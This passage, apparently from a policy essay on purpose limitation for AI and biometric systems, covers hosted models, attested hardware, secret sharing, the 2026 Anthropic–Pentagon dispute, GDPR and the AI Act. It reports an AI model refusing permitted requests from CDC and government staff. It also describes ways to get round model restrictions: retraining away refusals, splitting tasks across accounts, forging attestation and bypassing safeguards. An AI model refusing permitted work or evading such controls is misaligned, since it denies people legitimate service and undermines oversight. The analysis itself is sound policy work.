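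The developer could avoid the problem of captured signers by destroying the signing key, so that nobody could ever change the rules. But then nobody could repair flaws in the restriction either, so a successor would only have to wait until someone found one.

### When the provider keeps the weights

Hosted access avoids the problem of the operator having physical control of the machine. The hospital sends its X-rays to the developer's servers and gets answers back. The provider can see the images, any accompanying text, the answers, which account sent each request and how often that account sends them. A company that supplies only the computers may see just as much. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that, without protected hardware, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory.

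Hosted access lets the provider compare a customer's use of the model with the use it signed up for. If the hospital started sending passport photographs, the provider could ask why, refuse them or suspend the account. It could also withdraw the model from everyone at once, which no developer can do after releasing the weights. A successor that took over the hospital would inherit an account and perhaps a contract, but neither would let it run the model once the provider stopped serving its requests. Hosted access therefore restricts the successor much more strongly than anything researchers have trained into weights.

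The provider can see each request but still doesn't know the reason for it. A hospital employee could ask for an ordinary fracture report and pass the answer to an insurer. A customer who expected a refusal could split a task into harmless-looking parts or use several accounts. The customer could also train its own model on the answers or switch to a downloadable one.

The provider's power to withdraw access can also hurt patients, who may lose a legitimate service if the provider goes bankrupt or has a dispute with the hospital. The hospital could keep a backup model, but if the backup ran on the hospital's own machines, the successor would inherit it too.

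Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend storing the weights encrypted, and for especially risky models they suggest keeping the key service offline except when the system needs to load the weights. They warn that even an encrypted copy is worth stealing, because a thief could keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. They also cite a RAND report that strongly recommends trusted execution environments for models that powerful states might try to steal. The report also calls for protection against physical attacks, which Intel's and AMD's guarantees don't cover.

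The provider can also relax the restriction itself, because it has the weights, writes the filters and decides which customers they apply to. It might do so to win a large contract, or because a court or a new owner ordered it to. In an ordinary hosted service, outsiders would have no way to tell. Hosted access therefore makes the restriction depend on the provider's promise instead of the operator's, which helps only if the provider has different interests from the operator and can withstand pressure to relax the restriction. A ministry that hosts a model for its own agencies is unlikely to meet that condition.

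### Checking requests that nobody can read

Protected hardware can make hosted access more private but harder to police. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a provider using such hardware can't read users' queries, and a subpoena can't force it to hand them over. This would benefit patients, but a provider that can't read the hospital's requests also can't notice if they change from X-rays to passport photographs.

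The provider could put the check inside the protected area, where an attested program would read each request, refuse those outside the permitted use and report only the number of refusals. Apple's servers already restrict outgoing information in a similar way. If customers' devices accepted only software in a public log, the provider could no longer quietly drop the check for one customer, because the altered program would have a different measurement. This would improve substantially on an ordinary hosted service, as long as nobody could forge the attestation.

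The check could still enforce only what the developer had written into the program. Suppose an insurer buys the hospital and uses the fracture detector to find applicants with old injuries and refuse them cover. The images come from approved scanners, the program gives only its two permitted answers, and every measurement matches. If the insurer also wants an estimate of bone density, it needs a new program, but the attestation for that program will be just as valid once someone has approved it. A patient could use the attestation to check which version was running, but not to find out that an insurer was reading the answers or who had the authority to approve the next version.

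## What happens when someone else takes control of the system?

A new owner gets a system's machines, accounts and passwords on the day it takes over. Whether it can use the system for another purpose depends on what it still needs from people it doesn't control. Control can change hands by force or by sale, a government can pressure whoever has it, or the existing owner can change its mind about how to use the system.

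### Captured scanners in Afghanistan

American forces in Afghanistan used handheld scanners to record people's fingerprints, irises and faces and compare them with a watch list. The scanners stored the list on the device so that soldiers could use them without a connection, so anyone who picked one up could also search the list without contacting a remote server. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, military sources told journalists that the group had obtained some of the scanners.

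People feared that the Taliban would use the captured scanners to find interpreters, soldiers and others who had worked with the Americans. The capture of the scanners is better documented than their use. EdalatNejad and colleagues, who designed Janus partly with this danger in mind, write that the Taliban did use the devices to determine who had links to the US Army. But they mention this in only one sentence, citing another work, and don't say how many people the Taliban identified or what happened to them.

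There is good evidence that such a scanner could expose people. In 2022, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought several used American military scanners online. One, which cost $68, held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people.

A captured Janus station would be much less useful because it could no longer search the collection once the other office stopped responding. EdalatNejad and colleagues also wanted the stored data to stay safe for at least 20 to 30 years, since biometrics can still identify a person decades later. Few of the protections tested on face templates come with evidence about attackers that far in the future.

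### A genetic database in bankruptcy

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its most valuable assets included DNA data from about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million but lost to a $305 million offer from the TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit founded by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder and former chief executive of 23andMe. A court approved the sale in June, over the objections of several states.

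23andMe's privacy policy had warned customers that their data might change hands in a bankruptcy. Both bidders promised to follow the existing policy, and TTAM said customers could still delete their data. This made the outcome milder than many customers had feared, but the safeguards came from the bidders' promises and the court's supervision. The company held the data in a form it could read, so any buyer could have read it too.

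About 1.9 million customers asked 23andMe to delete their data in the months after it filed for bankruptcy. Deletion was the one protection that didn't depend on who won the auction. But it could not recall data that the company had already shared with researchers, and the data of a relative who stayed in the database would still reveal part of a customer's DNA.

### The same owner with a new policy

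OpenAI and Google both loosened their published limits on AI use without a change of ownership. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policies, but kept a narrower ban on using them to develop or use weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

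Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also gave military customers looser terms than it gave the public. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what the military version of Anthropic's policy allowed by January 2026, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In negotiations with the Pentagon, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

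There are reasonable arguments for letting a country's armed forces use these models, and a company may learn enough about its models to justify a change. Still, anyone who had relied on the earlier terms had no way to hold the company to them. Anthropic's limits on military use were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

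The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that the government might use to compel it to comply. The designation would remove Anthropic as a supplier, whereas invoking the act would imply that the government needed it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal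 agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If one of them offers a similar model on looser terms, the government can use that model for the forbidden purpose without breaking any restriction in Claude.

Changing suppliers still took time. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Under Secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei the day after the formal designation. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

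### Why did the developer's power count as a security risk?

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also thought the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The first of these fears depends on Anthropic being able to reach a model that the Pentagon is already running. In *Anthropic* (2026), Axios reported on a court filing in which the company said it had no "kill switch" and could not see what happened after deployment. The evidence supported Anthropic, and in the California case nobody disputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. The company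 has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. By then the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It now argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

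On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to restrictions that Anthropic admits it builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from carrying out tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

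Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have had good motives for the restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber".

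The developer's power is greatest when the user wants an upgrade, and this is a stronger argument than the one about remote shutdown. If the Pentagon had an unaltered copy of a Claude model on its own machines, Anthropic couldn't stop it from running, but the copy would soon be out of date, and only Anthropic could train its successor. A user who held the weights might be able to train away the refusals, as researchers have done with downloadable models, but would still depend on the developer for a better model.

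At the hearing in May, two of the judges had also stressed how unpredictable the model was. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model carefully, but it applies equally to any model the Pentagon might buy instead, so only the restrictions distinguish Anthropic's case.

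### How could two courts disagree?

The courts were applying different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case is broader and covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The Washington appeals court had "no quarrel" with the conclusions Judge Lin reached in California under the narrower definition. The judges did disagree about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington found that it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term.

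CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the decision depended heavily on how the majority read two verbs. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, thinks this reading could make openly declared licence terms count as a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress had been concerned with subversion by deceit and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

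If the majority is right, the ruling creates a problem for technical purpose limitation in American defence contracts. A supplier that builds in a limit on use, and keeps it against the customer's wishes, is designing the product not to do something. The more effective the limit, the more clearly it fits the majority's definition. The ruling doesn't require the government to exclude every such product, but it makes exclusion easier.

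The Pentagon's argument also deserves weight. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical product. Soldiers can plan around a tool that never does a certain task more easily than around one that might refuse after an operation has begun, or whose maker might dispute the contract halfway through.

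Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to request one. He took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. The offer still illustrates a problem with emergency exceptions that need an outsider's approval. An outsider who can refuse may delay the user in an emergency, but the limit wouldn't restrict anything if the outsider always agreed.

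On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

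### When a government uses the provider's switch

Anthropic could not shut off its models on the Pentagon's systems, but it could shut off those on its own servers, and in June 2026 the government made it do so. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June. By the company's account, the letter required it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

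The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, thought that the order had a plausible legal basis but that the facts were unclear.

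A hospital that relied on one of those models would have lost the service that evening, whatever the reason. The provider had the power to stop misuse, and the order used that power against customers who had done nothing wrong. The order did not force Anthropic to relax a restriction, as Hegseth's threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have.

Spreading control among several institutions is meant to make such orders harder to enforce.

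### Who holds the pieces of an iris code?

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives people a digital credential showing that they are human and have registered only once. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a string of bits called an iris code. World then compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled. It is checking for double registration, as the aid agency does, but among millions of people in many countries.

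World at first kept its iris codes in a single database. In May 2024, it announced that it had split them using secret sharing and deleted the old collection. Bloemen and colleagues developed their faster iris-matching method for this system, though it could also serve the Red Cross. The method uses three parties, any two of which can together recover a code.

A straight line shows how this works. To protect a secret number *s*, the system picks a random slope *a* and calculates

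*f(x) = s + a·x*

It gives *f(1)* to the first party, *f(2)* to the second and *f(3)* to the third. If *s* is 7 and *a* is 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. The first two parties can subtract 10 from 13 to find the slope, 3, and then subtract 3 from 10 to get the secret, 7. The first party alone has only one point on the line, and each possible slope would give a different secret. The real system uses arithmetic that wraps round like a clock face, so one share reveals nothing about the secret. As in Janus, the parties compare iris codes without reassembling them.

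Janus needs both of its parties, so either can block a new use. Under World's arrangement, two parties can approve a new use over the third's objection. In exchange, the system is partly protected against data loss, because two surviving shares are enough to recover the data.

The parties that World has named include Nethermind, a blockchain engineering firm, and university groups at Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany and Berkeley in California. They could refuse a new use more easily than two departments of one ministry could. A single government would have to persuade or compel institutions in more than one country, since a German court, for example, has no direct power over Berkeley. A buyer of the company behind World would not acquire either university.

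But separate holders won't necessarily make separate decisions. If all three run software that World supplies, they might install an update without noticing that it performs a new search. If World also chooses the holders, a new owner could try to replace a reluctant holder at the next renewal. The split would limit the purpose only if the holders read each new program, had the right to reject it, and could survive losing World's business. The split also doesn't cover the Orb, so a successor who controlled its software could keep copies of new scans, as could happen at a captured Janus station.

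Regulators were concerned with consent and deletion as well as secrecy. In December 2024, the Bavarian data protection authority ordered World to let users have their iris data erased, to obtain explicit consent for some of its processing, and to delete certain records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, and wanted the courts to clarify whether data split in this way still counted as personal data. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data collected from Kenyans. World had designed the split to keep anyone holding the split data from reading the iris codes, but that did not settle whether it should have collected the codes or whether people could have them deleted.

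### What a successor needs

The table lists what a successor would need to get past each kind of restriction, and whether they would normally get it by taking over the operator.

| Restriction | What a successor must obtain | Does it come with the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy, privacy promise or query limit | Nothing | Yes |
| Fuzzy extractor | Photographs to compare with the records | Often |
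| PolyProtect and other keyed templates | The key; if the key resists inversion, also photographs or a better attack | The key does |
| Homomorphic encryption | The decryption key | Yes, unless an outsider holds it |
| Refusals trained into a model | The weights and some retraining | The weights do, if the operator runs the model itself |
| Knowledge left out of a model's training | Retraining, or documents supplied with each question | Often, in the operator's files |
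| Pictures recoded for one model | The authorised model | Yes, if the operator runs it |
| Functional encryption | The master key or, if nobody kept it, the original data | Only if the operator kept one of them |
| Matching against an approved list | The approvers' consent to a new list | No |
| Protected hardware with an outside key service | Approval of a new program, or a forged attestation | No, but the operator's physical access may allow a forgery |
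| Chips that enforce signed rules | Signatures from the required number of organisations | No |
| Hosted model | The provider's consent | No |
| Janus | The other office's cooperation | Yes, if the successor takes over the whole organisation |
| World's split iris codes | The cooperation of two of the three holders | No |
| Template kept on a person's own card | The person's cooperation, or a new photograph | No |
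| Decentralised contact tracing | Contact records that the server never had and phones have since deleted | No |

If the successor can't repurpose the system using only what the operator controls, it needs cooperation from someone outside the operator. Getting that might take a court order, a payment or a threat, and a state has more of these options than a company. Legal power can't recover records that no longer exist, but a state could order people to hand over data still on their phones.

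The table treats each restriction separately, but a real system usually has several. A hosted model may have trained-in refusals, a usage policy and a filter on the provider's servers. If the provider agrees to a new use, it can change all three. An operator with its own copy of the weights can ignore the policy and the filter, and has to retrain the model only to remove the refusals. A designer therefore has to check whether one party could remove several restrictions at once.

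### Should anyone be able to lift the restriction?

A designer who wanted the strongest protection would try to make the restriction irrevocable, although there are good reasons to hesitate. The operator would destroy the keys, keep no original data and give nobody the power to approve a new program.

A restriction can be wrong from the start. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. The restriction made no allowance for the possibility that a public health agency might have good reason to make them. The federal court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission. If the restriction had been irrevocable, the agency would have had to accept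 the refusals or find another model.

An irrevocable restriction would also prevent security repairs, as with a chip whose signing key the developer has destroyed. It would hinder oversight, which often requires a use that the builders left out. To check whether a hospital's fracture detector misses more fractures in women than in men, an auditor would have to link its results to patients' sex and later diagnoses. A system that allows only the original calculation would prevent this. Courts and regulators may also need to act on individual records. An order like the Bavarian one can have no effect unless someone is able to find and erase the person's data, and if the data are in several places, every holder has to cooperate.

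Some new uses would help patients. The insurer that bought the hospital might want to estimate bone density to refuse people cover, but a doctor might want the same estimate to treat osteoporosis before a patient breaks a hip. A technical limit on the calculation would block both. Patients could have new scans for treatment, but a researcher studying which signs on an X-ray predict a fracture ten years later would have to start with new scans and wait ten years.

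The most important objection in a democracy is that whoever writes the purpose into the machine decides for everyone who comes later, including voters and their representatives. Amodei accepted in February 2026 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Builders can also have bad purposes. A government that expected to lose an election could use the same techniques to design a surveillance system that its successor couldn't redirect or open to investigation.

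This objection is much weaker when the limit consists of not keeping data. If a health ministry deletes its contact-tracing records, a later parliament can still set up a new programme and ask people to join. It loses only the ability to use the old records for purposes people weren't told about when they provided them. Similarly, locking a model restricts only the copies of that model, and the state can commission another. An irrevocable limit on one system therefore leaves most political choices open, as long as there is time and money to build a replacement. The limit is harder to defend if the locked system is the only one of its kind, or if it keeps doing harm while people wait for the replacement.

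Designers could also make it easier to stop a use than to add one. Any one of several independent approvers could suspend a use immediately, while a new use would require agreement from all of them and a public waiting period. Repairs could go through faster once outside experts had checked that they left the system's purpose unchanged. These rules would give a successor no quick way to redirect the system, but would still allow audits and corrections.

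Under this arrangement, one approver could stop food aid or a hospital service out of caution, under threat or by mistake, and the interruption might harm the people who depend on it more than the misuse would. A waiting period that works for a research project could be too long in an epidemic. The operator and the approvers would need to agree in advance which services must continue during a dispute and who can authorise an urgent exception. The operator would also need a way to reach that person at night.

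## What do law and licences add to technical restrictions?

An outside key holder can refuse a new use more easily if the law forbids it. Law also binds operators who hold every key themselves, and most technical restrictions do little to stop them. The European Union has rules on changing the purpose of personal data and of AI systems, and developers add their own limits through licences and usage policies.

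### When may an organisation reuse personal data?

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. They may later process the data for a new purpose only if it is compatible with the original ones. Scientific research and statistics count as compatible, provided there are safeguards.

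For other purposes, Article 6(4) lists five factors: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Using patients' X-rays to check whether a hospital's scanner needed recalibrating would probably pass, but selling them to an insurer would fail on almost every factor. The hospital makes the initial judgement, which a regulator or court may overrule. Because safeguards count in favour of the new use, encrypting data can make repurposing easier to justify.

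An organisation can also use data for an incompatible purpose if people consent or if EU or national law authorises it. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate to protect an important public interest, such as national security or the prosecution of crime. A parliament can therefore open a border database to the police, much as Singapore's existing police powers overrode the minister's assurance about TraceTogether. Judges can strike down a disproportionate law, but only if they are sufficiently independent.

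The GDPR itself may change. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate package containing GDPR amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### Why the rule fits data better than models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* describes a hypothetical case in which medical researchers train a model to detect depression from speech, using recordings of volunteer psychiatric patients. An insurer, or a company that assesses job interviews, then obtains the model. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and both the training data and the finished model may be anonymous. If they are, the purpose the patients agreed to would not limit how the model is used.

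The GDPR would still apply when the insurer ran the model on a customer's voice, and its rules on health data are strict. But the insurer could announce from the start that it was recording calls to assess risk. The customer's recording is new data, so purpose limitation would not bind the insurer to any earlier purpose, regardless of what the patients were told.

Some models contain personal data because they have memorised parts of their training data. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* notes that there is no practical way to remove such data from a trained model without considerable expense and environmental harm. Even if removal were practical, removing one patient's recordings would probably leave the model just as good at detecting depression.

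### Should the purpose follow the model?

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose two ways to close this gap. In the stricter version, people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. In the other, people may train a model on a data set only if the model's purpose is compatible with the data's original purpose. Only the stricter version would stop the insurer by itself, because its limit would pass to each new holder of the model, while the other version applies only to training. They see trained models as a source of power over society as a whole, including people who never contributed data, and want public control over how the models are reused.

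The main objection to purpose limitation is that much of the value of data lies in reuse. *Reviving Purpose Limitation* collects several statements of this view, including one from the legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who thought that Europe would have to abandon purpose limitation altogether. The paper also gives the example of training a model on recordings from voice-operated devices to predict the speakers' health, which it considers a beneficial form of repurposing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier fear insurers having a similar ability.

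The paper replies that many systems could work with much less data, because adding more brings diminishing returns in tasks such as search and image recognition. This is a good argument for collecting less, but reuse may still be worthwhile, since even a small data set may be more valuable for its second purpose than for its first.

The proposal also fits general models poorly. People wrote the text on the web for many reasons, and few of them had AI training in mind, so a strict reading would forbid most language models, while a looser one might restrict nothing. The proposal suits the depression detector much better, because the researchers collected one set of recordings for one stated reason.

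### What the AI Act does about a new purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's claim that the reuse of models plays no role in how the EU's AI Act assesses risk was partly written before the act was final, and is too strong for the current text. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. These include managing the risks, documenting the system, arranging human oversight and having the system assessed against the act's requirements. High-risk uses include many in recruitment, education and law enforcement. Article 25 therefore makes many new uses more expensive without forbidding them.

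*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not altered the chatbot, because the change of purpose triggers the rule. A court can consider why someone wants an answer, which neither encryption nor attestation can do.

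The boundary is less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its staff and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. It also doubts that the rule suits AI agents, which might start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding to use them for it.

If the system was already high-risk, a new purpose requires a new assessment unless the first assessment covered the change. Providers can therefore spare themselves or their customers a later assessment by describing the system's purpose broadly at the start. A broad purpose also weakens technical purpose limitation, because more later uses fall within it.

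In July 2026, the EU amended Article 25 of the AI Act. The original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, and can be fined for not doing so. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A new provider that ignored such a restriction would have to meet the act's requirements without the original provider's help, which adds a practical obstacle to the legal one. However, according to datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not count if the provider's marketing promotes them.

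None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives delays in writing the technical standards as one reason.

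Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Repurposing often requires no design change, so it is unclear how the exemption would apply to an old system with a new purpose.

### Who can enforce a licence?

Developers also restrict the use of their models by contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven explicitly prohibited surveillance. Developers decide for themselves what to prohibit and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

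A developer that hosts its model can suspend a customer's account. Once it has released the weights, it would have to go to court to enforce its terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that it would win in the United States. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, even in obvious test cases such as people using openly released image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent.

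A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, and a software owner's power to forbid usually comes from copyright. Copyright does not protect purely functional things, and Henderson and Lemley think a model's weights are probably purely functional. If so, people may not need the developer's permission to copy them.

The licence terms might still bind a user as a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. If a company accepts the licence, downloads the model and posts a copy online, a police contractor who downloads that copy has no contract with the developer. The developer could sue the company, but this would not get the model back from the police.

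Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in this, because many of the terms restrict competition or discourage honest research. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they advise developers to rely more on technical measures. The experiments on tamper resistance make that advice hard to follow for anyone who releases weights.

A statute can strengthen a licence. Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers must require their licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee is then legally required to stop using the system.

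Defenders of licences can reply that most users comply without being sued. A hospital with a legal department, an insurer and a need for updates is unlikely to build a service on a model it has no right to use. Klyman thinks the policies are difficult to enforce but still have a significant effect on the market. Henderson and Lemley point to many violations, but these do not show what share of users break the terms. This argument is plausible for ordinary businesses, and for staff who would otherwise adopt a new use without thinking. It is much weaker for an institution that has already decided on the new use, as the Pentagon had when it rejected Anthropic's terms.

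### A face matcher handed to the police

Suppose an airport gate in an EU country compares each traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. The interior ministry has kept the photographs and gives them to the police along with the face-matching model. The police want to search street footage for suspects.

Confirming that a traveller is who they claim to be is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but identifying people at a distance is. Once Article 25 applies, anyone who converts a system from the first use to the second would take on a provider's duties. The act already bans the police from identifying people in live footage of public places, except for listed purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

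The table compares the main restrictions on this new use.

| Restriction | Does it stop a thief? | Does it stop the police? | Does it stop a later government? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Only by threat of punishment | Yes, unless another law authorises the use | Until it changes the law | National parliament, within EU limits |
| AI Act, Article 25 | No | No, but it adds duties | No, but it adds duties | EU legislature |
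| Developer's licence | No | Only if they agreed to it and the developer can enforce it | Rarely | The developer |
| Restriction trained into the weights | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Anyone with the weights and suitable data |
| Protected hardware with an outside key holder | Yes, unless the thief can forge an attestation | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, unless it can also compel the key holder | The key holder |
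| Deleting the passport photographs | Yes, for the photographs | Yes, for the photographs | Yes, for the photographs | Nobody |

Law does most to restrain the police, who have budgets to lose and need courts to accept their evidence. It does little to stop a thief in another country, against whom encryption works better. Legal limits are stronger than a promise because a later government inherits them along with the system, but that government may have the votes to repeal them. Repealing EU law would be harder because it would need the support of other countries. Repeal also normally requires a vote in public, whereas an operator can loosen a threshold or approve a new program without telling anyone.

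### Where law and technology reinforce each other

Deleting data protects people from later governments, but an operator has little reason to delete anything that might prove useful. A law can require deletion while the original purpose still has political support, and repealing the law later would not bring the data back. Regulators can sometimes make companies delete models too. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from its users' pictures.

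The 2026 amendments to the AI Act require technical purpose limitation in a narrow case. The new Article 4a lets developers use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check a system for bias when no other data would do. They must place technical limits on reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once the bias is corrected. Developers could therefore audit the fracture detector without leaving a permanent file that a successor could search.

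Another amendment, in force since 2 December 2026, concerns AI systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers must have reasonable technical safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result of using the system "without requiring significant technical modification". This standard is realistic because people can easily retrain a model, but it makes the duty weakest against those most determined to remove a restriction.

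An independent key holder needs legal support as well. A statute could require the key holder's consent to any new use, protect the holder from dismissal, and give it the right to challenge an order in court. This would work best if the key holder were in another country, since a government could otherwise change the statute to remove these protections and then demand the key.

Attestation could make such laws easier to enforce. A law could allow the police to run only programs that an outside auditor had examined, and an inspector could then use attestation to check that they were running the audited program. In 2026 the EU's AI Office gained related powers over some systems built on general-purpose models, including demanding access and appointing independent auditors. An inspector with similar powers over the police could also ask who had received the matches and how they had used them,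 which attestation would not show.
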